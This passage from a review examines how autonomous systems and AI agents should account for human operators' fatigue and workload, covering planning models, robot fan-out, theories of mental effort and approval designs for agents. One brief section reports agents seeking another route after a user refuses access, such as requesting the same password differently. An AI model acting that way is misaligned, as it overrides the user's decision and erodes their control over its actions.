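Frustration may depend more on the pattern of events than on the amount of work, and a load describes patterns poorly. Bacchus and colleagues offer a more flexible method. Their standard example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. They write such conditions in a logic of the past, with operators for "at the previous step", "at some time in the past", "always in the past" and "ever since". Each condition carries a reward or a penalty, and at each step the planner adds up the rewards and penalties for the conditions that hold.

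The costs in the load example can be written as rules of this kind:

- add 1 when the operator helps;
- add 0.5 if they also helped one step ago;
- add 0.25 if they also helped two steps ago;
- add 0.125 if they also helped three steps ago.

Representing the load exactly would take an endless list of rules, each covering one step further back and adding half as much as the rule before it. Stopping after four rules underestimates the cost of a request by at most 0.125. A rule for frustration could add 0.5 to any change of level that follows two other changes in a row. Neither a counter of takeovers nor a load can express that rule.

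The algorithm then works out how much history the planner must track. For each rule, it finds what must have been true one step earlier for the rule to hold now, then keeps working backwards in the same way. This produces labels that summarise the relevant past, and the algorithm attaches one to each state. The labels and the moves between them form an automaton, a simple machine that changes from one condition to another as events occur. The resulting problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

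Labels can save a great deal of space. A complete record of the last five levels in a four-level scheme has 1,024 possible values. The frustration rule needs only three labels: no changes in a row so far, one change, and two or more.

A tired operator also responds differently, so the same action may lead to different next states depending on history. *Rewarding Behaviors* covers only history-dependent rewards and assumes the rest of the process is Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove extend the approach in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* to processes whose next states also depend on history.

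Someone still has to know the rules, which is easy for coffee delivery because the designer decides what counts as a proper delivery. But the designer can't decide what wears an operator down, and a guess that three changes in a row are annoying may have the wrong number or the wrong pattern. The algorithm will build a planner that is correct for the rules it receives, even if those rules are wrong about the operator.

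### Inferring tiredness from results

Counters, loads and rules all describe the work, so using them means assuming that its effect on the person is known. Costen and colleagues treat the operator's condition as hidden and estimate it from how well the work goes. In their drone example, the planner keeps a belief, which is the probability that the operator is alert, and updates it after every photograph the operator takes.

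With their success rates of 0.9 for an alert operator and 0.3 for a tired one, the updating works as follows. Suppose that the planner believes the operator is alert with probability 0.9, and the next photograph is bad. An alert operator takes a bad photograph with probability 0.1 and a tired one with probability 0.7, so the new belief is

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.56

A second bad photograph lowers the belief to about 0.16, if we ignore the chance that the operator has become tired in between. At a belief of p, the operator's chance of a good photograph is 0.3 + 0.6p, which is better than the autopilot's 0.6 only if p is above 0.5. A planner that optimized only the next photograph would therefore leave the operator in control after one bad photograph and switch to the autopilot after two.

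The belief also changes because work is tiring. In Costen and colleagues' example, an alert operator stays alert through each task with probability (1/2)^(1/n), so the chance of still being alert after n tasks is one half. If n is 7, the probability for each task is about 0.91. Once tired, operators stay tired, whether or not they are working. The wider framework has a separate model for an operator who is not in control, which could include recovery, but in this example rest only delays tiring.

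Costen and colleagues compared three planners over 2,000 simulated missions at each fatigue rate. The first inferred the operator's condition from the photographs. The second used the fixed counter from the 2016 model. The third treated tiring as random but did not use the photographs, and it did so badly that they dropped it from the later tests. The first planner burnt the least petrol. This suggests that the gain comes from using the photographs, and that modelling fatigue as random achieves little by itself.

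They also tested the effect of a designer getting the fatigue rate wrong. Both remaining planners assumed that n was 7, while the true value ranged from 1 to 13. When operators tired sooner than expected, the counter kept giving the controls to tired people and used much more petrol. The other planner reacted to the bad photographs and stayed closer to the best possible result. The simulated operators, however, really did have two conditions with fixed success rates, whereas a real operator's bad photograph might also be due to wind or a dirty lens.

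Inferring alertness from results has a more serious weakness when the concern is the operator's burden. It may work well for finding operators who have begun to make mistakes, but it will miss those who are wearing themselves out to avoid them. The experiments on felt fatigue suggest that people can keep their results steady by trying harder. An operator who does so keeps producing good photographs, which raises the planner's estimate of the probability that they are alert, and the planner then gives them more work.

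The competence-aware system also does not immediately extend to hidden states, such as a driver's fatigue, and Basich and colleagues give two reasons. If it is uncertain whether the driver who hit the brakes was tired, the system cannot determine which entry in the feedback profile to correct. And because they define competence for each state, it is unclear what competence means when the system has only a belief about the state.

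### When the operator's answers drift

Besides changing what a request costs, the history changes the operator's answers, which undermines the proof that a competence-aware system will find the best level. That proof requires the operator's responses to come from one fixed distribution, which the system's estimate of λ approaches as it collects more answers. The responses of an operator who tires during the day come from at least two distributions, and the estimate can only approach some mixture of them.

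The delivery robot at the crossing shows how this affects a decision. With a weight of 2 on the operator's cost, crossing under supervision has a total cost of 7.8. Asking for approval costs 6/(1 − r), where r is the share of requests the operator refuses. Suppose the operator refuses 10% of requests in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, when they are too tired to judge the traffic with confidence.

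| | Refusals | Approval | Supervision | Better level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10% | 6.7 | 7.8 | Approval |
| Afternoon | 40% | 10 | 7.8 | Supervision |
| Average of both | 25% | 8 | 7.8 | Supervision |

A robot that has learned the average cost will cross under supervision all day. This is the right choice in the afternoon, but in the morning the cost of each crossing is about 1.1 higher than it should be. More data will not correct this, because the average is already accurate.

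A tired operator who stops objecting is more dangerous. Operators who have stopped watching closely make few overrides, and the system counts the lack of overrides as evidence that it can do without supervision. The main safeguard is that the system must ask the operator before it adds a level, but if overrides are rare because the operator is exhausted, the system is relying on that same person's judgment. Basich and colleagues also prove that the system never uses a level the operator would not allow, but this helps little when the operator is too tired to object.

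None of these planning papers measures which way real operators drift. Basich and colleagues simulated one human who changes. This person's consistency, the probability of giving the response they consider right, starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1 after each route. The system learned about as fast as it did with a human whose consistency was always 0.9 or 1, while a constant 0.8 required roughly twice as many signals. This supports their argument that early confusion does little harm. But the simulated human improves for four routes and then stops changing, whereas fatigue wears off overnight and comes back the next day.

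The system's rule for ending exploration could make matters worse. Once the estimated benefit of further feedback is close to zero, the system stops trying new levels and settles on whichever has the lowest estimated cost. If this happens while the operator is rested, the levels it settles on will suit a rested operator and may not suit a tired one.

One remedy is to estimate λ from only the most recent answers, say the last 20. The estimate would then track changes in the operator's behavior through the day, but it would be noisy. If the operator refuses 20% of requests, an estimate from 20 answers will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. At the crossing, the better level changes at a refusal rate of 23%, so the robot would often switch levels by chance, and the operator would have to put up with the switching.

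The version of the system that adds missing features to its model might do better. If "takeovers in the last hour" were an available feature, the system could learn that recent work changes this driver. But it adds only features that help predict feedback, so it would miss the added strain on a driver who gives the same answers when tired.

### An operator state the system can observe

Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, repair the model more directly. They accept the criticism that the original treats the human as "a stationary black box oracle", and they add an operator state with values such as tired, busy or available. The feedback profile λ, the human cost function ρ and the takeover function all depend on this state. A new function, T_H, gives the probability that the state changes, given what the system is doing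 and at which level. The load in the worked example would fit this scheme easily, since manual control raises it and unsupervised driving lets it fall.

The convergence proof holds again because the tired operator and the rested operator now have separate, fixed response profiles. At the crossing, the robot would learn 10% for one and 40% for the other, and choose the right level for each.

The proof requires that the system always observe the operator's condition. It also requires labels fine enough that responses don't drift within one of them, which is doubtful if "tired" covers everything from mild fatigue to near sleep. And the system must keep encountering every combination of situation, action and operator condition, so it can learn how tired people respond only by continuing to call on them. If a designer sensibly forbids that in κ, the system won't get the data it needs.

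Mahmud and colleagues tested the model on a version of the drone problem in which the operator also serves other drones. The operator is available, partly available or busy, and asking for help with a photograph costs more when they are only partly available. The table gives average results for four planners that already know how the operator responds.

| Planner | Task reward | Cost to the operator | Total |
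|---|---|---|---|
| Costen and colleagues' model, operator's condition visible | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Costen and colleagues' model, condition visible and operator's cost counted | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual system scores lowest on the task itself but has the best total because it relies on the operator much less. Most of the improvement over the original system appears by the third row, which suggests that knowing the operator's condition and including the human cost matter more than the details of the model. When the systems had to learn how the operator responds, the contextual system learned to use the best level in every state, while the original did so in only 78% of states.

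In a second simulation, of delivery vehicles with remote operators, the original system reached the best level for every action it took when the weather and time of day stayed the same, though it learned more slowly. When these conditions varied, the share of its actions at the best level sometimes fell as low as 70%, and it queried the operators about twice as often as the contextual system did.

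In the two simulations, operators become busy because demand is high, or their connection becomes unstable, but they never tire. The results are good evidence that a planner should know about conditions that change the cost of help, but they don't show how well the model would handle a condition that the planner's own requests cause, such as fatigue.

### What each repair requires

These repairs differ in how much they enlarge the planning problem, what has to be measured, and how much they reveal about the operator. The truck simulation is a convenient baseline for comparing size. It has 50 combinations: five positions for the car, times five possibilities for the oncoming vehicle, times two for whether that vehicle has given way. Including the three possible previous levels raises the total to 150.

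| Repair | States (150 without it) | What someone must measure | What it reveals about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter from 0 to 9 | 1,500 | Number of takeovers | How often they have worked |
| Decaying load, rounded to 10 values | 1,500 | Times of work and rest, and how fast this person recovers | When they worked and rested |
| Rules about the last three steps | 600 | Recent takeovers, and which patterns are tiring | Very little, and only briefly |
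| Hidden condition, alert or tired | 300, plus a belief | Results of tasks, and success rates when alert and tired | A running estimate of how tired they are |
| Observed condition, alert or tired | 300 | The operator's condition at every step | The condition itself |

(The rules only quadruple the number of states because the previous level already shows whether the driver helped at the last step.)

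Any computer can handle these numbers of states, but more states can require more overrides for the system to learn from. The original system needed slightly more than 100 overrides to learn the truck manoeuvre. If it had to learn separately for ten values of a load, it could need up to ten times as many, all of which add to the driver's work. A designer can reduce this number by assuming that neighbouring values lead to similar responses. The model with a hidden condition has only 300 states, but planning with beliefs is much harder than planning with known states. Costen and colleagues could solve the simpler models exactly, but for theirs they ran three million trial simulations to get an approximate answer.

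The number of states grows faster with a team of operators. Mahmud and colleagues include every operator's condition in the state, so five operators with three possible conditions each multiply the number of states by 243. Sharing one operator between several machines causes a different problem, because a robot that counts only its own requests will treat the operator as rested even after they have spent an hour helping other robots. Costen, Gautier and colleagues study this arrangement in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, with an operator whose attention or skill is hidden. The machines then have to pool their information about the operator, so data on the operator's load that could have stayed inside one car has to go to a central system.

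Mahmud and colleagues argue that a fleet can reasonably obtain the information their model needs. It can find out whether an operator is busy or has a good connection, but finding out whether an operator is tired is much harder. A camera pointed at the operator's face might help, but it would obviously intrude on their privacy. The deploying organisation could ask, but operators who lose shifts when they report being tired will soon learn to hide it.

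The hidden-condition model's estimate may be the most troubling of these records, even though it needs no camera. It is a guess about a worker's physical state that the worker may never see, and an employer could easily use it to decide whose contract to renew. It also doesn't distinguish tiredness from lack of skill, since both produce bad photographs.

For most systems, a decaying load seems the sensible place to start. It uses times that the system already logs, it accounts for rest, and the car can delete it at the end of the shift. It needs a recovery rate for each person, which a designer without data will have to guess, but a rough guess is likely to work better than a fixed value, which amounts to assuming that the operator never gets tired.

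## Opportunity cost and theories of mental effort

A workload measure that decays over time stays at zero during an hour of uneventful watching, unless the designer counts watching as work. That hour still has an opportunity cost, because the operator could have spent it on something else. Engineers who study robot teams have a simple rule that helps calculate this cost when the alternative is helping another robot. Some psychologists also use opportunity cost to explain why concentrating feels like effort.

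### How many robots one person can run

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. If a robot patrols a warehouse alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of an operator's attention before it can go on, its neglect time is eight minutes and its interaction time is two minutes.

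The robot takes up two minutes in every ten, or a fifth of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this fraction the robot's attention demand. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, is one divided by it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can run alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's attention, the fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5. The operator has time to attend to four other robots while the first runs alone, and the added 1 counts the first robot.

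The rule also lets us calculate how much patrol time is lost when the operator attends to something else. Two minutes of attention keep a robot going for eight, so spending two minutes on something else while a robot stands idle loses eight minutes of patrol. If no robot needs help, no patrol time is lost.

Crandall and colleagues point out that in a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. A robot that can run alone for only three minutes doesn't fit into a team of four if the other three need two minutes of attention each, however long those three can run alone.

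Neglect time, or how long a robot can be left alone, depends partly on how much loss of performance people will accept. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes while other tasks drew them away. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or turn-by-turn instructions had nearly stopped making progress. An operator can therefore leave a waypoint robot alone for 30 seconds only if 40% is acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich add that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time without any change to the robot.

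The rule gives a high fan-out only for machines that the operator can ignore. A driver who has to stay ready to brake may touch nothing for an hour, but they can't ignore the car during that time, so the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one. The opportunity cost of supervising a car is therefore about the same as that of driving it, although Basich and colleagues scored supervising as a tenth of the effort.

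### Waiting for the operator

A fan-out of five holds only if the robots need help one at a time, in turn. If two stop at once, one has to wait, and an operator who is busy every minute never catches up.

A standard queueing calculation shows roughly how much this matters. It assumes that neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with averages of eight minutes and two minutes respectively. The last column gives the team's output as a multiple of the output of one robot that never has to wait.

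| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 0.9 min | 2.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 1.6 min | 3.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 min | 4.0 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.6 min | 4.4 |

Five robots do the work of four, even though the operator has nothing to do for a fifth of the time. The fifth robot's own output is about 0.8, but its requests lengthen the queue, and the other four lose about 0.24 between them. A planner that looks after the fifth robot alone would leave this loss out. So would a fixed price per request, because a two-minute request that goes ahead of three waiting robots adds six minutes of delay and the same request adds none when nobody is waiting. (The loss doesn't belong in ρ, since it falls on the other robots' work and not on the operator. A planner for the whole fleet would count it as delay.)

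Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting into the rule itself:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

An average wait of two minutes would cut the warehouse operator's fan-out from five to three. The wait depends on the number of robots, so a figure measured with one team size is only a rough guide for another team size.

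Their wait time includes the time a vehicle spends in a queue and the time it needs help without the operator noticing. To measure both, they had twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. Unnoticed problems accounted for an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% even with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

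The operators struggled most with software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the ranking of the versions is weak evidence. However, unnoticed problems accounted for the largest share of waiting time in every version.

Larger teams can also make each interaction longer. An operator who turns to a new robot first has to work out where it is and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and think it is probably the main limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do. If every additional robot in the warehouse added 15 seconds to each interaction, the most one person could run would fall from five to three, before counting any delays from queueing.

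People who have too many robots to supervise can choose which ones to ignore. When Crandall and colleagues gave 24 people three robots each and a set of targets to find, their model predicted the finishing times fairly well in simple mazes. In complex mazes, with robots that needed a lot of steering, people finished sooner than predicted. They had parked the robots in different regions and ignored any robot that had no target nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any target, and it would work much less well for drones that each had their own mission.

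### The feeling of effort

An operator with one patrol robot is free 80% of the time, but a driver supervising a car is never free and may find the watching hard work, even though they do almost nothing with their hands.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, attribute such feelings to the other things the mind could be doing. The mental processes that people use for things like planning and resisting distraction can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up the next best use. They argue that the feeling of effort is how people experience this weighing of costs and benefits, and that it pushes them to put less into the task at hand. If they are right, the strained driver has not used up any mental resource.

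Daydreaming has a special place among the alternatives in the model, according to *Feeling the force*, because it is immediately pleasant and a person can start at almost any time by taking some attention away from the task. A hard task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so the hard task should feel like more effort. The balance also shifts away from the task over time. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, the model explains this shift by assuming that people expect less and less benefit from full attention as they get to know a task.

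Opportunity cost theory predicts that the effort of supervising a car that rarely makes a mistake depends on how the driver copes. A driver who keeps paying attention gives up daydreaming for a benefit that seems smaller with every uneventful mile, so the effort should grow. If they let their mind wander, the effort should stay low, but they may miss a moment when they need to intervene. A driver who reports an easy shift may therefore have supervised badly. The theory also implies that a phone within reach makes watching harder even if the driver never picks it up, because it raises the value of what they are giving up.

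*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used people's choices to measure how much mental effort lowers the value of a monetary reward. The reduction varied with the mental load, the size of the reward, the person's age and how much they tend to engage in thinking. A designer could use the same method to estimate how much operators dislike a minute of supervision, instead of guessing. The estimate wouldn't show whether they dislike it because it keeps them from daydreaming or because of something in the body.

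*Mental effort and discomfort* raises a difficulty for the theory. People rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Discomfort tended to rise, as the theory would suggest, but rated effort tended to fall. Only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. Kurzban and colleagues could reply that discomfort is the signal they have in mind, and that people rating "effort" were judging how hard the task was. Either way, studies of the burden on operators who supervise automated systems should probably ask about discomfort as well as effort.

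### Fatigue and boredom as different costs

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, accept the general idea but argue that a complete theory has to name the alternatives and explain why their value changes over time. They propose two alternatives, thinking over what has already happened and exploring something new, and suggest that people feel the value of the first as fatigue and the value of the second as boredom.

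In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, rest has value because it makes time for replaying past events, which the model assumes can't happen during action. Replay lets a learner improve their estimates without new experience. Suppose that step A leads to step B, and B leads to a reward of 10. A learner starts with a value of 0 for both steps and moves each estimate halfway towards the value of what follows it. On the first run, A stays at 0 because B still has no value when the learner leaves A. B then rises to 5. If the learner now pauses and goes over the run in their head, A rises to 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the brain does something like this in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

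For exploration, they cite a common formula from machine learning for how much someone stands to learn from an option:

value of information = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the number of choices made so far and nᵢ is how many of them went to option i. Suppose an operator has looked at the monitoring screen 90 times out of 100 and at something else 10 times. The formula gives 0.32 for the screen and 0.96 for the alternative, a gap of 0.64. After another hundred looks, all at the screen, the gap is 0.79. If watching the screen is otherwise worth 0.7 more than the alternative, the operator should keep watching at first and want to stop by the end, although nothing about the job has changed.

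This account seems to predict more boredom than fatigue for someone watching a system that almost never needs help, because little they see is worth thinking over and the value of looking elsewhere keeps rising. A trainee, or an operator whose system has just had a major update, would have more to think over and might get tired before getting bored.

The formula includes how often someone has looked but not what they saw. In the experiments in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people came to avoid the more monotonous of two options, and how unpredictable each person's experience had been was a major predictor of their choices. An operator watching a busy junction should therefore be able to keep watching for longer than one watching an empty motorway.

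Boredom can also change what operators do. *On the Function of Boredom* argues that it drives people towards new goals and experiences, even unpleasant ones. A bored operator might take over from a machine that was working well, just to have something to do. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, note that people will give up money and time to avoid mental effort, but suggest that boredom may be an exception to the rule that less work is better. This is another reason not to assume that cost always rises with load.

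### Does mental effort use something up?

The older explanation of mental fatigue is that effort uses up something in the body. In the best-known version of this explanation, self-control draws on a limited supply of energy, perhaps glucose, and people do worse when it runs low.

Agrawal and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that mental effort is tiring because it uses up glucose. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have challenged the evidence for this theory. Glucose levels don't seem to be related to the mental functions that are supposed to depend on them. Vision also accounts for some of the brain's largest demands for glucose, so recognising faces should be more tiring than long arithmetic, but most people find the opposite.

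These are strong objections to the glucose explanation, but effort could still wear on the body in other ways. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes that the parts of the brain that do effortful work weaken with long use and overload. That could happen even when the brain has plenty of fuel. In the model, this weakening is one of several limits, alongside energy, opportunity cost and the mind's narrow capacity for demanding tasks.

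The two views are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. *When do we experience effort?* rejects cost-based theories of effort, but it points out that a feeling that signals costs could signal direct ones, such as metabolic resources or damage to the body, as well as forgone alternatives. The remaining dispute is over whether a long watch has effects that only recovery can remove. If an operator's fatigue reflects only forgone alternatives, they should improve as soon as the job becomes worth more to them, for instance through a bonus, whereas a worn-out operator should improve less. But the test is hard to interpret, because people can respond to a bonus by trying harder for a while, whatever the cause of their fatigue.

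### A change of task or a rest

A more useful difference between the theories is in what they predict will restore an operator after a long watch. The table is an interpretation, because none of the theories includes a prediction for this case in quite these terms.

| Theory | A different task | A rest |
|---|---|---|
| Effort as opportunity cost (Kurzban and colleagues) | Helps if the new task is worth more to the operator | Helps, since the mind is free for other things |
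| Fatigue and boredom as separate costs (Agrawal and colleagues) | Relieves boredom, but not fatigue | Relieves fatigue, but may itself be boring |
| Weakening through use | Helps if the task uses other parts of the mind | Helps |

The most relevant experiment is Helton and Russell's, which Agrawal and colleagues describe. People did a monitoring task, then rested, kept monitoring, or did one of three other tasks before a final period of monitoring. Those who rested did best in the final period, and those who kept monitoring did worst. Of the three other tasks, verbal matching had the least in common with monitoring and restored performance most. Detecting letters and remembering positions overlapped more with monitoring and restored performance less.

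A change of task can help, but rest helped more, which counts against the idea that operators only need something new. This doesn't settle the dispute between the other explanations, because the task that made the fewest demands on the same abilities was also the biggest change. An experiment that varied how interesting the new task was, while keeping its overlap with the original task constant, would separate the two.

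*A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* examines whether a decline in performance during one task carries over to the next. The two declines were only marginally correlated, and boredom explained part of the decline within the first task. An operator whose performance drops during a long watch may therefore still do reasonably well on a different task afterward.

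Whether an activity counts as rest may depend on the person. *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* proposes that leisure restores people less when they feel they are missing something better. A bored operator might recover little during a break spent in an empty room thinking about going home.

For a firm that rotates its operators, moving someone from one car's video feed to another is barely a change. An hour of answering customers' calls would probably help more, and a real break more still. But rest also has an opportunity cost, which depends heavily on how many machines the operator runs. In the warehouse, an operator with one robot can take a ten-minute break just as it sets off, and the robot will stand idle for only two minutes. If the firm staffs to the full fan-out, with five robots in perfect rotation, the same break delays each robot by ten minutes,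 for a total of fifty.

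## How design choices move effort between designers and operators

Firms can protect operators with breaks, and designers can build systems that need operators' help less often. Basich and colleagues point out that this trades the designer's effort against the operator's. The designer doesn't have to write any constraints into the autonomy profile κ if the driver reliably overrides every move the car must not make, but writing them in advance leaves the driver with fewer moves to override.

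### Rules written beforehand

Suppose the law forbids a car to drive itself in school zones. The designer can mark the zones on the car's map and have the car hand over control at each one, or can leave them unmarked and rely on the driver to take the wheel. The driver steers through school zones either way, but if the zones are unmarked, the driver also has to watch for school signs everywhere else. By marking the map once, the designer saves every driver from having to do this on every trip.

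Relying on overrides also works only if drivers never miss a moment when one is needed. If a fleet passes 1,000 school zones a day and its drivers intervene correctly in 99% of them, the cars break the law ten times a day.

Rules can add to the operator's work too. A designer who is unsure how well the car copes with rain may ban self-driving in all rain, and drivers then have to steer through drizzle that the car could have handled. According to Basich and colleagues, allowing only one level of autonomy for each action makes planning simple but may rule out the best arrangement. Allowing every level keeps that arrangement available but makes planning slower and the system less safe. They recommend tight limits where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where tests, which the designer has to do, show little risk.

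*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes rules of this kind for a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow. They also need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a file there might control the agents' own permissions. The developers worked out the folder rules only after trying the system.

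*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general version. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows those it classes as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. It classes actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The software holds up safe actions if the classes are too coarse, but very fine classes are a burden to keep up to date, so the designer's work continues after the system is in use.

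### Escalation thresholds

Many systems give each result a confidence score and send those below a threshold to a person. Lowering the threshold saves people work but lets more errors through. Improving the scores can save work without this increase in errors.

A firm that wants 80% of its cases right could use either of two agents, each right 70% of the time. Its reviewers are right on 90% of the cases they check. The first agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so each review raises the chance of a correct result from 70% to 90%, and people have to review half the cases. The second agent is always least confident when it is wrong, so people can check only cases it got wrong. Each review then raises the chance from 0% to 90%, and they have to review 11% of the cases.

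In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference of the same kind between real systems. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in its answer. The researchers set each system's threshold on half the audits and tested it on the other half.

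GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. But to meet the same reliability target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would require 96 more reviews.

The researchers added a five-percentage-point margin to the target when they set the thresholds. With that margin, reviewers would have had to check nearly half of the cases for either system if they had picked cases at random. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.4's confidence scores saved reviewers less than half as much work as Sonnet 5's. A designer could therefore spare reviewers a lot of work by improving an agent's confidence scores, even without improving its answers.

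However, nobody reviewed the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, though they acknowledge that escalated cases may be harder than average. If the reviewers of the first imaginary agent got only 80% right, they would have to review every case instead of half. Fatigue that makes reviewers less accurate could therefore increase their workload.

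A review rate is a poor measure of workload unless it is multiplied by the number of cases, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. If each review takes ten minutes, a 30% rate means five hours of work a week for a clinic with 100 weekly audits, and 500 hours for a hospital group with 10,000.

### Approving actions, plans or batches

A designer also chooses how much each approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how existing agents do this. In its restricted mode, the coding tool Gemini CLI prompts the user before every action. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one request. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later to approve the finished code.

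Suppose a task takes 20 actions. If the user needs 15 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take five minutes and interrupt the user 20 times. Approving a plan upfront might take three minutes and interrupt them once, but the user then has to judge the steps before seeing what they lead to. The agent may also depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

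*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses a request. Someone who refuses access to a password file may soon face a different request that needs the same password. A designer could prevent this by letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Some users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Because all the reports describe problems, they can't show how often prompts prevent them. But they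 suggest that a vague prompt leaves each user to do work that the designer could have done once for everyone.

### Explanations and reversible actions

An explanation can save the operator from working out why the system did something, but reading it takes time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against counting an explanation as evidence unless it makes some check possible, such as running a test or replaying the agent's steps. If a coding agent reports that it fixed a fault and supplies a test that failed before the fix, the reviewer can run the test in seconds. With only a fluent explanation, the reviewer has to read it and then check the code anyway.

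If an action is reversible, the operator has to respond only when something goes wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers. An agent reads files without asking. It announces medium-risk actions, such as drafting an email, and gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. It waits for approval before doing anything irreversible or expensive.

If two actions in 100 are wrong, a user who must approve every action responds 100 times, while a user who only cancels the wrong ones responds twice. But a 30-second cancellation window works only if the user is looking at the screen, so they have to supervise even if they rarely press anything. A longer window would let them look away.

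Undoing an action may not solve the problem either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model classified the runs, so these counts are approximate. Restoring an agent also doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. If the designer hasn't provided a way to do so, the operator has to deal with the consequences.

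### Learning from past overrides

A system can also learn some of its rules from the operator's earlier responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that stops asking about web searches because the operator always approves them. This saves the designer and the operator work, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of a real preference.

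The competence-aware system learns from refusals and overrides as well as approvals but, like the simulated delivery robot, it may lack the features that explain them. In an example from Basich and colleagues, an operator approves only half of a robot's attempts to open doors. Adding door size to the model shows that the operator approves every attempt to open a light door and refuses every attempt to open a heavy one.

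Their method for finding such features is called iterative state space refinement. The system looks for a situation where it has many operator responses but still can't predict the next one. It then searches the sensor data that its planner doesn't use. For each promising feature, it trains a new model of the operator's responses on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the best feature passes a final check, the system adds it to the planner's description of the world.

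Basich and colleagues tried this in the parked-truck simulation with three simulated drivers. One took over in bad weather, another when cars queued behind it, and the third when the car waited too long. With refinement, it took fewer than 50 overrides for the car to use the best level in all or nearly all the situations it met.

Without refinement, the car couldn't predict when the driver would object, so it settled on handing over the wheel in many situations it could have managed. Once the driver took over, they had nothing to override, so the car received no evidence that the handover was unnecessary. Drivers would have kept doing this extra work until a designer noticed the missing feature.

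Refinement needs no extra answers from the operator, but the designer must still provide sensors that detect the relevant features. Adding every feature from the start is a poor alternative because each one multiplies the number of states the planner must consider.

Basich and colleagues analysed override data from the prototype car's two safety drivers, and the results suggest that it would be hard to choose the right features in advance. One feature's correlation with the second of three kinds of override was −0.15 for the first driver and 0.26 for the second. Another feature's correlations were similar for both drivers: −0.38 and −0.37 for the first kind of override, 0.26 and 0.31 for the second, and 0.21 for both drivers for the third. A designer might therefore begin with one model for everybody and let the car adjust it to each driver.

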